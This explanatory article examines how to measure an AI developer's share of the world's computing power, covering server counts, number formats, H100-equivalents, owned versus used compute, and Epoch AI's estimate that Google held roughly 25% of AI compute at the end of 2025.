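# How large a share of the world's computing power an AI developer has, and how far that power can be moved to other work

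## The question and the units it is asked in

Compute means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation that someone does with that capacity. A company's share of the world's compute is the company's compute divided by everyone's. This share matters to people who study artificial intelligence (AI) because AI models take enormous amounts of calculation to make and run, and because a few companies own most of the machines suited to that work. People often make a stronger claim, that one company controls a large part of the world's computing power. That claim also assumes something about what the company could do with its machines.

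People were already arguing about such a claim in 2014, in an online discussion of how a capable AI might legally acquire resources. One participant asked readers to imagine that Google's founders had first built an AI, which then invented the search engine and the business around it. The participant added that Google now controlled "a very large proportion of the world's computing resources". A sceptic asked in what sense that was true, and people went on to argue about several different claims.

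The simplest version of the question was about servers, the computers that fill data centres. One estimate gave Google 2 to 3% of the world's servers, on the order of 2 million machines, which implies a world total of 67 to 100 million. A rough check against electricity use agreed with the estimate. The most generous guess was 4%, while 10% was considered very improbable and 40% was ruled out.

The sceptic also estimated Google's possible share from its revenue. The semiconductor industry was about ten times Google's size, so Google could buy perhaps 15% of the world's chips if it spent its whole revenue on them and nothing on electricity, buildings or programmers. One participant replied that most of the industry's leading firms sold memory, phone chips and communications parts, which have little to do with this kind of computing. Intel, AMD and Nvidia made nearly all the main processors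 and graphics chips outside phones, and their combined revenues were about $62 billion, according to figures participants quoted. Google's revenue for 2013 was between $55 billion and $60 billion, so spending all of it on chips would equal roughly nine-tenths of those three firms' sales. Google actually spent about $7 billion a year on capital expenses of every kind, including land and buildings.

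The sceptic put Google's entire fleet at the equivalent of a handful of supercomputers, though a reply objected that this estimate assumed five-year-old processors and a benchmark that favours graphics chips. The sceptic also argued that Titan, a single supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, would be more useful for most problems than every computer Google owned, because compute is not interchangeable. Many programs gain nothing from graphics chips, and few calculations can be split into a million pieces that never need to exchange results. The sceptic's example of one that can was SETI@home, which sent pieces of radio-telescope data to volunteers' home computers.

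The first participant eventually conceded that the phrase had been under-specified and overstated. That was fair, but the concession covers two separate faults, one about the size of Google's share and the other about whether servers are interchangeable. If Google had owned 40% of the world's servers, the point about Titan would still stand, because it concerns how the machines were connected and what they could run. Google's share would still have been 2 or 3% even if every server could do every job equally well.

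So the dispute contains a question about size and a question about use, and evidence on one gives little help in answering the other. Measuring a developer's share requires choosing a world total and then counting computing power from company accounts, chip shipments or electricity use. Whether the developer's machines could do a particular other job depends on how often the parts of that job exchange results, which arithmetic it uses, and whether anyone else has a contract for the machines.

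*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts Google's current share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 25%. That is about ten times the 2014 figure, but the two can't be compared to measure growth because they count different things. The 2014 figure counted servers of all kinds, one by one, while the new one counts only specialised AI chips, weighted by speed.

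### From the chip to the data centre

A processor is a chip that carries out a program's instructions. Nearly every computer has a central processing unit, or CPU, a general-purpose processor that can handle long and varied sequences of instructions. An accelerator is less versatile so that it can do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists the main families as Nvidia's GPUs (which originated as graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One of these chips draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

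A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. It may have a CPU and no accelerators, or it may have several accelerators. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server, for example, has eight H100 GPUs. A cluster is many servers joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job, and a supercomputer is a large cluster. A data centre is the building, including its power supply and cooling. It can house one cluster, several clusters, or thousands of unrelated servers. An organisation's fleet is all the computers it owns or rents, wherever they are.

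A count of servers doesn't reflect most of this. A server with one old CPU and a server with eight H100s each count as one, so a company that buys few but powerful machines will seem to have a smaller share of computing power than it does.

### Operations per second, and in which format

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's way of storing a number that may not be whole, such as 0.0317, and an operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. Chip makers quote speeds in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

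The size of an operation depends on how many bits, or binary digits, the computer uses to store each number. With 64 bits it keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, with 16 bits about three, and with 8 bits only one or two. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI models work surprisingly well with low-precision arithmetic, but many scientific simulations still rely on 64-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps.

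Nvidia's H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022, shows how much the format matters. These are the rated speeds that NVIDIA (2023) gives for its fastest single-chip version, with the 16-bit and 8-bit entries adjusted as explained below:

| Number format | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 34 |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | about 990 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 |

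Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, which is most of the computation an AI model requires. Their speed exactly doubles when the numbers are shortened from 16 to 8 bits, in line with the doubling rule. Going from 64 to 16 bits would make them four times as fast under this rule, but they become about fifteen times as fast because Nvidia designed the chip mainly for short formats.

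This adjustment is easy to get wrong when copying figures from a datasheet. NVIDIA lists 1,979 for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 for 8-bit. According to a footnote, these speeds assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero, and they fall by half without it. So 1,979 is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, and confusing the two gives an error of a factor of two. There are smaller discrepancies too, such as NVIDIA's product page listing 60 where the datasheet lists 67.

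The H100's fastest figure in the table is about 58 times its slowest, so a speed in FLOP/s means very little unless its author names the number format. Comparing an AI fleet rated in 8-bit operations with a scientific supercomputer rated in 64-bit ones overstates the AI fleet's relative speed. On the H100's figures, it does so by a factor of about thirty, or nearly sixty if the scientific program cannot use the tensor cores.

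### The H100-equivalent

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, and analysts need a common unit to add them up. The one that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. One H100e is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity. To convert a fleet, take the rated 8-bit speed of each type of chip, divide it by 1,979, multiply by the number of chips of that type, and add the results:

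H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × rated 8-bit speed in teraFLOP/s ÷ 1,979)

Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built near Memphis, is a convenient example because its owner has published the chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation. Each Hopper chip counts as 1 H100e and each Blackwell chip as 2.53, so the total is 200,000 + (30,000 × 2.53) = 275,900, or about 276,000 H100e. That is roughly 546 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, and people may prefer the H100e because it gives smaller numbers.

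The ratio can also be below one. Amazon's Trainium2, which performs 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a ratio of about 0.66, while Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3. A company's market share therefore depends on whether chips are counted by number or by computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but more than 66% of the computing capacity.

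Epoch AI says it counts 8-bit operations because the major AI companies now use 8-bit formats widely. Another format would give about the same ratios between most accelerators, since they speed up by similar factors as the format shrinks. The count includes 8-bit operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, and for a chip that has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed instead.

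A more serious weakness is that the H100e is based on chips' rated speed. A chip reaches that speed only when data arrives fast enough to keep it busy, which depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for running finished models that takes memory and communication into account. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises the results, which suggest that the difference is large. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A company's share in H100e could therefore be quite different from its share of the capacity to serve users. The unit is also no guide to capacity for 64-bit scientific work, because two fleets with the same H100e can have very different 64-bit speeds.

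### What the machines are doing, and for whom

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does its task well, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* adds research, which most descriptions of AI computing leave out. Companies run experiments at many scales before the final training run, which produces a named model.

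OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, it used most of its compute for research and development, mainly for experiments. A final training run can use a small share of a company's chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta held more than 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of that year.

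The company that runs these jobs often does not own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Owned compute is the capacity that belongs to a company, whoever runs work on it. Used compute is the capacity on which a developer runs its own work, whether it owns or rents the machines, though Epoch AI also counts any idle chips at the developer's disposal.

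At the end of 2025, by the same estimates, Google owned 4.98 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million (the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten). Google DeepMind, the division that develops Google's AI models, used 1.58 million, a little under a third of that total, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Some of the remaining chips were not running yet, and others were used by cloud customers or for Google's own products, such as its advertising systems. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google therefore ranks first by ownership, where OpenAI barely appears, but OpenAI may have ranked slightly ahead of DeepMind by use. The two intervals for use overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed.

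Compute can legitimately be counted by owner or by user, but adding the two totals together counts some chips twice. For example, a TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is part of both Google's owned compute and Anthropic's used compute.

### Stock and new supply

The stock is all the capacity that exists on a given date. New supply is what manufacturers add over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock of AI compute at around 20 million H100e in May 2026. The 2014 discussion mixed the two measures, since the 2 to 3% was a share of the stock of servers and the 15% was a share of one year's output of chips.

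The two shares would stay close together in a market that changed slowly, but the supply of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth is a steady 2.5-fold a year and the latest year's supply is 1, the year before contributed 0.4, the year before that 0.16, and so on, for a total of 1.67. The latest year then accounts for 60% of all the capacity ever made, and the latest two years for 84%. Growth has not been steady, but the faster growth of 2023 would only make the older chips a smaller part of the total.

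A single quarter can therefore shift the picture. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs that Google designs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* converts these to 2 million H100e. Google's entire stock of TPUs nine months earlier came to about 3.7 million H100e. (Not every new TPU need go to Google, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number for itself in 2026.)

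Chips also take time to install. Sales figures count them at delivery, and Epoch AI allows one and a half to six months for installation. Because purchases are growing so fast, even a short delay leaves a large part of the stock idle. Epoch AI's central estimate is that only 69% of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was in operation.

A share therefore goes out of date quickly. Suppose a company holds 25% of the stock, keeps all its chips, and buys only 10% of the next year's supply. If supply grows 2.5 times a year and this year's supply is counted as 1, the existing stock is 1.67 and the next year adds 2.5. The company ends that year with 0.67 out of 4.17, so its share drops to 16%.

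## Choosing what counts as the world's computing power

In the last example, the company's share fell because the world's total grew. The share also depends on what the total includes, and people who argue about computing power use at least four totals. The widest covers every computing device on Earth, including phones and games consoles, and suits questions about how much of humanity's calculation one organisation could do. A total of data-centre servers is better for questions about who runs the machines behind websites and online services. For questions about who could train and run the largest AI models, the total should count only accelerators, because developers use little else for that work. For questions about what those developers could do this month, it should also exclude accelerators that are not yet installed.

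### Every computing device

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the best-known attempt at the widest total, covering 1986 to 2007. They divided the technologies for storing, sending and processing information into 60 categories, and for each kind of computer they multiplied the number of machines by the performance of a typical one. They measured processing in instructions per second, where an instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes their results in *Global computing capacity* (February 2016). The world's computers could carry out 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 and 196 billion billion (about 2 × 10^20) in 2007.

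General-purpose computers, which can run any program, supplied only about 3% of the 2007 total, down from 40% in 1986. The rest came from application-specific chips, which are built for one kind of task, such as drawing graphics. Vipul Naik gives Hilbert and López's breakdown of that 3% in his 2014 notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Personal computers had 66% of it, games consoles 25%, phones and pocket organisers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, and supercomputers 0.03%. A company that owned every server in the world would therefore have had 3% of 3%, or about a thousandth of the world's installed capacity, and about an eighth as much as the world's games consoles.

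Installed capacity is what machines could do if they ran at full speed all day, which most don't. Personal computers use 6 to 9% of their capacity, according to an estimate by Hilbert and López that Naik cites. Weighting each kind of machine by how much it runs raises servers' share of general-purpose computing from 3% to 11%, and supercomputers' share from 0.03% to 4%, because their owners keep them busy. Each kind of machine's share of the world's computing power therefore depends on whether we measure capacity or use.

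Naik also guessed that in 2014 all the world's computers could manage 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s at full capacity and were actually doing 0.1 to 10. (One zettaFLOP/s is 10^21 operations per second.) The low end of the capacity range is about what Hilbert and López's growth rate would produce. Application-specific computing had grown 83% a year up to 2007, and seven more years at that pace would multiply the 2007 total by 69, to 1.3 × 10^22 operations per second. Naik put the computers of Google and Facebook at perhaps 50 to 100 petaFLOP/s, possibly more. At 100 petaFLOP/s (10^17 operations per second), Google would have had 0.001% of his lowest capacity estimate, while people that year were crediting it with 2 to 3% of the world's servers.

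### Checking the total against its price

Naik's estimate implied more hardware than the world could have paid for. Katja Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, tripled his range to bring it up to date and multiplied it by the going price of about $3 per billion operations per second. That made the world's computers worth between $100 trillion and $10,000 trillion, or 40% to 4,000% of the world's entire wealth of about $250 trillion.

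AI Impacts estimated the world's computing power from spending on hardware. People spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015, a wide range because the published market figures disagreed badly. At $3 per billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), that money would buy 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If hardware lasts three years, and people had bought as much in each of the two years before, the total in use comes to 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts thought this was probably too high, mainly because purchases had been growing and not everyone buys the cheapest hardware, so it divided the lower end by four, giving a range of 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

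This solved the earlier problem, but the bottom of the new range was less than half of what Hilbert and López had counted for 2007, and the world's stock of computers had surely not shrunk. AI Impacts raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20 and kept the top. Even the top of the range implied growth of at most 25% a year since 2007, whereas Hilbert and López had found annual growth of roughly 60% for general-purpose computers and 85% for application-specific ones.

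AI Impacts did not settle whether hardware prices had begun falling more slowly or people had cut their spending. The choice of unit may partly explain the apparent slowdown. AI Impacts treated an instruction and a floating-point operation as similar, and on the prices it cites, a billion per second of either cost about $5 in 2007 and $3 in 2015, which would be a very small fall for eight years. If one instruction isn't equivalent to one floating-point operation, the 2007 inventory can't serve as a lower bound for the 2015 range, and the slowdown may never have happened. AI Impacts now warns that its estimate is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

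AI Impacts later estimated a narrower total in *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It took consulting firms' estimates of annual GPU sales, multiplied them by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought in each year, and assumed that a GPU lasts about six years. The result was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with bounds of 1.41 × 10^21 and 7.77 × 10^21. Google's TPUs made up less than 1% of this. The sum mixes 32-bit speeds for GPUs with 16-bit speeds for TPUs, and it seems to include the graphics circuits inside consumer devices such as Apple's. Even a very large AI project uses a tiny share of a total this broad. Google trained PaLM, a leading language model of 2022, for 64 days, and AI Impacts calculated that this took about 0.01% of the capacity in its total.

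Nobody appears to have published an all-device inventory for 2025 or 2026, or a comparable count of the world's servers. One reader of AI Impacts tried to update the widest total to November 2021 and got 1.5 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, around a tenth of what Hilbert and López counted for 2007. The reader used 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s for a typical personal computer, but the machines in the reader's own examples run at several trillion. Correcting this error, a factor of 1,000, gives 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for personal computers. That figure assumes four billion personal computers, some of which are actually phones, so it is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

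### Accelerators, counted from revenue

The records for accelerators are much better, because a few companies design nearly all of them and investors expect those companies to report their sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It uses the company's comments to investors to divide that revenue among chip models, and then divides by an estimated price:

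number of chips = revenue × that model's share of revenue ÷ average price

The weakest part of this estimate is the price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Reported prices vary, partly because some are for whole servers. The estimate can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and (after correcting for how he counted them) 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because the first is too high and the second too low, the model's total in H100e is only about 7% below Huang's.

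There is less evidence on the other designers. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them, then estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' counts. These estimates can change substantially, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than previously assumed, and raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%. In March, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a reduction of roughly 0.7 million H100e, because Amazon had disclosed better figures.

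Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers together had sold around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Separately, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, projects 100 million H100e in December 2027 and describes this as ten times the stock of March 2025. That implies 10 million in March 2025, and the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to about 9.6 million by then. The agreement is encouraging, but any estimate of this total relies heavily on what is known about Nvidia's sales.

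The capacity that designers sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to the January figures (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1). The later estimate of 2.5-fold a year starts in 2024, so it excludes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

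These rates allow a rough guess at the current total. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the designers it covers, so those designers together shipped about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year from there, designers would have sold a little over 50 million H100e in total by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, so actual sales, as Epoch AI publishes them, would be a better basis for calculating a 2026 share.

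### What the count leaves out

Gaming cards are probably the largest omission. Epoch AI's figures for sales up to March 2023 add up to about 400,000 H100e, or 4 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. That is a tenth of AI Impacts' total for all GPUs and TPUs at that date, so even allowing for older data-centre chips, most of the world's GPU capacity must have been in consumer devices. Consumer devices are much less likely to hold most of the capacity now, because the 20 million H100e can perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second. AI Impacts' 2023 total would equal about a fifth of that, or two-fifths at its upper bound. Consumers have bought more graphics cards since, so the omission could be larger. The omission matters a good deal for a claim about "the world's computing power" but very little for a claim about who can train large models, since the cards are spread across millions of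 homes.

Epoch AI also leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and believes there are far fewer of them than of Google's or Amazon's. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to about 0.9 million H100e, so the missing chips would probably add less than 5% to the world total.

Epoch AI's records leave out older chips, since they start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others. Nvidia's 2022 sales came to only about 0.27 million H100e. If its earlier sales came to twice that and all those chips still worked, including them would raise the total by less than 3%. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this error can't be large, because all the sales it records from before 2024 come to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the total. A forum post, *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*,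 supports the low figure for those years, with a guess that about 1 million H100e were produced in 2023.

Epoch AI's world total already includes most smuggled chips, because Nvidia's revenue includes their original sale. Smuggling does distort how the total is divided among owners. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips. Trade records for 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI analysed in September 2026, are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia alone. At $25,000 per H100, that is about 120,000 chips. They would be 0.6% of the world's total, but they would raise Chinese companies' holdings by more than a tenth.

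### Accelerators that are running

Epoch AI estimates how much of the 20 million was in operation at the end of 2025 by using the sales total from an earlier date. If installation takes one quarter, the chips sold by the end of September were running by the end of December, which gives about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. The gap between capacity sold and capacity running is this wide because more than a fifth of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the last three months of the year.

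Neither delay fits every buyer. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". But Nvidia may record a sale when it supplies a server manufacturer, some time before the final customer has anything to install.

Another approach is to count working machines directly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does this for more than 500 systems, using public data from 2019 to 2025. This method needs no assumption about delays, but owners don't announce every machine they build, so the total is a minimum for the world's computing power.

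The installation delay matters most for a developer whose capacity is known from its running data centres. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 was about 9% of all accelerators sold, 11% of those running if installation takes one quarter, and 14 or 15% if it takes two.

### One fleet against several totals

Suppose a company owns 5 million H100s, about the capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, and 4 million of them are running. The table compares this fleet with the totals above. The comparison is based on eight H100s per server and 68 trillion 32-bit operations per second for each H100, twice the 64-bit speed of its ordinary circuits.

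| World total | Size of the total | Size of the fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, 2014 | 67 to 100 million machines | 625,000 machines | 0.6 to 0.9% |
| Accelerators sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 5 million H100e | 25% |
| Accelerators running, one-quarter delay | 16 million H100e | 4 million H100e | 25% |
| Accelerators running, one- or two-quarter delay | 12 to 16 million H100e | 5 million H100e | 31 to 42% |
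| Personal computers, 2021, about 32-bit | 1.2 × 10^22 per second | 3.4 × 10^20 per second, 32-bit | 3% |
| Personal computers, 2021, about 32-bit | 1.2 × 10^22 per second | 9.9 × 10^21 per second, 8-bit | 82% |
| Every device, 2007, in instructions | 2 × 10^20 per second | 9.9 × 10^21 per second, 8-bit | about 5,000% |

Both of the 25% figures are sound, because each counts the company's computing power and the world's on the same basis. The 31 to 42% figure is wrong because it includes the company's uninstalled chips but leaves out everyone else's. The server share is calculated correctly, but the total is old and doesn't account for speed.

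The 5,000% figure is clearly wrong, partly because the total is nearly two decades older than the company's chips and partly because the two are measured in different units. An instruction may do no arithmetic, or it may set off hundreds of multiplications on a chip with tensor cores, so instructions can't be converted into 8-bit operations at a fixed rate. Dividing one by the other would therefore be meaningless even if the result looked plausible.

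The 82% figure is more likely to mislead people because it looks possible. It comes from mixing number formats. Rating the fleet in 32-bit operations lowers the result to about 3%.

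## Estimating what a company owns

The 5 million chips in that comparison are an estimate, because Google doesn't publish a count of its accelerators. Few buyers do. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but it never confirmed how many it bought. Epoch AI therefore starts from the sellers. It takes the number of chips each designer sold, divides them among the buyers, and adds any chips that a buyer designs for itself:

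owned compute = sum over outside designers of (H100e sold × buyer's share) + H100e of the buyer's own chips

It then compares the result with the buyer's capital spending and with data centres whose size is roughly known, and gives an interval around it. The sales figures come from the revenue method described above. The buyers' shares of those sales are harder to find. Their shares of Nvidia's sales matter most because Nvidia has sold most of the world's AI compute.

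### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the buyers

Nvidia doesn't say how much each large customer buys, but it tells investors what percentage of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest ones combined. "Large cloud service providers" accounted for around 50% in most of the quarters from late 2024 to July 2025. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. The four cloud providers' share had therefore fallen, since the later figure includes Meta's purchases as well as theirs.

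Many of these chips pass through server manufacturers such as Dell. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages include these indirect sales, because the hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of the revenue.

In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI converted both sets of estimates to a common scale and averaged them, with rounding. It then divided the averages by 0.88, because data-centre products made up 88% of Nvidia's revenue and hyperscalers presumably don't buy gaming cards.

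The analysts' figures stop at about the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in the year before. The shares therefore needed adjusting:

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | Capital spending fits an unchanged share |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | Capital spending grew too fast for 11% |
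| Amazon | 8% | about 9% | Nvidia's total for cloud companies |
| Google | 8% | about 9% | Nvidia's total for cloud companies |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7 to 8% | Capital spending roughly tripled |

The increases for Amazon and Google follow from subtraction. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 37% between them in 2024, so Oracle would have needed 13% to bring the four cloud companies to 50%. That is too much for a company with half of Meta's capital spending, so some of the other three must have gained as well. The adjusted shares of the four still add up to only 46 or 47%. Epoch AI's summary lists Amazon at 9%, but the adjustments Epoch AI describes would put it at 11%, which would close about half of the gap to 50%.

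Google's estimated 9% share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue is one of the less certain entries, because Google was buying far more TPUs that year and could have cut back on Nvidia chips. But the news site The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, and $10 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Epoch AI therefore considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for Google. It also considers a share as high as 15% unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

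A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, since large buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10%, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6%. Epoch AI also leaves out the slower chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which American companies had no reason to buy.

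### Checking the shares against spending and buildings

Capital spending is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Companies report the total but not how much they spent on AI chips. For Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's revenue by the company's assumed share of it, then checked whether the result was a plausible part of the company's capital spending.

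By this calculation, purchases from Nvidia made up about 30% of each company's capital spending in 2024. In 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $200 billion and Meta's capital spending was $72 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of that revenue, it would have spent $22 billion on Nvidia equipment, or 31% of its budget, barely more than in 2024. In Epoch AI's more exact version, the percentage falls. A flat or falling percentage seems wrong, because AI was presumably the main reason Meta's spending grew that year. A 13% share of Nvidia's revenue gives $26 billion, or 36% of Meta's budget. For Microsoft, an unchanged 21% share gives $42 billion out of about $110 billion, or 38%, which is plausible.

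Epoch AI also did the calculation in reverse, using each company's total capital spending to estimate how much it could have spent with Nvidia. This gave shares of 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Estimates from capital spending can therefore help identify a share that is badly wrong, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 11% from 13%.

Capital spending is even less informative about Google and Amazon. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, some $18 billion more than Meta. Its TPUs cost $12 to 13 billion, and the buildings and equipment to run them probably brought the total to several times that, which is more than the $18 billion difference. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, as the analysts believe, but its budget is also consistent with many other ways of dividing the money. Amazon spends the most of all, but a good part of that goes to warehouses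 and other retail infrastructure.

Oracle's estimated share can be checked against its largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. If Oracle bought 7 to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, it received just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters. The campus had about 250,000 H100e installed by September, roughly half that total. That is believable for a site built for OpenAI, Oracle's biggest cloud customer. If the campus had held 600,000, the estimated share would have been too low.

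Estimates based on data centres are less reliable when they depend on a guess about what share of a company's chips those data centres hold. Epoch AI originally put Amazon's total at 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but later cut this to 1.4 million. The original figure combined an estimate that two campuses held about a million of the chips with assumptions about how much of the total was elsewhere.

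### Google's fleet

Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If Google bought 8 or 9% of that, and its discount added 3 to 6%, it owned 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e in Nvidia chips. The full model, which is calculated from quarterly sales, gives 1.23 million.

Google's TPUs require a separate calculation, based on what Google pays Broadcom for them. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Roughly 65% of this came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking products. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of the accelerator revenue to Google, which puts Broadcom's TPU revenue at about $12 billion.

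The price of a TPU follows from what it costs to make and from Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. At a margin of 60%, Broadcom would sell it for $12,500, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of $12,000. Other analysts estimate prices from $8,000 to $13,000. The older TPUv6e sells for about $4,100. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, which implies an average price of about $6,000, so the revenue is reasonably consistent with the chip prices.

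With the TPUs from earlier years included, Epoch AI arrives at these figures for the end of 2025:

| Google's chips | Central estimate, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.23 | 0.95 to 1.58 |
| TPUs | 3.73 | 3.07 to 4.55 |
| Total | 4.98 | 4.25 to 5.85 |

The intervals come from a simulation that picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as a price or a market share, from the range that Epoch AI thinks plausible, and calculates the fleet from those values. It repeats this many times, and each interval covers the middle 90% of the results. Adding the other two intervals would give 4.02 to 6.13 million. The interval for the total is narrower because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far too low or both be far too high. This holds only if the errors are independent, as the model assumes, and they may not be. A mistake about Google's overall spending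 could push both estimates in the same direction, and the interval should then be wider. If Google bought fewer Nvidia chips whenever it bought more TPUs, the interval should be narrower.

Google's 4.98 million H100e is 25% of the 20 million that designers had sold. Dividing the ends of the interval by the same total gives 21 to 29%. This range slightly overstates the uncertainty, because any TPUs missing from Google's fleet are also missing from the world total.

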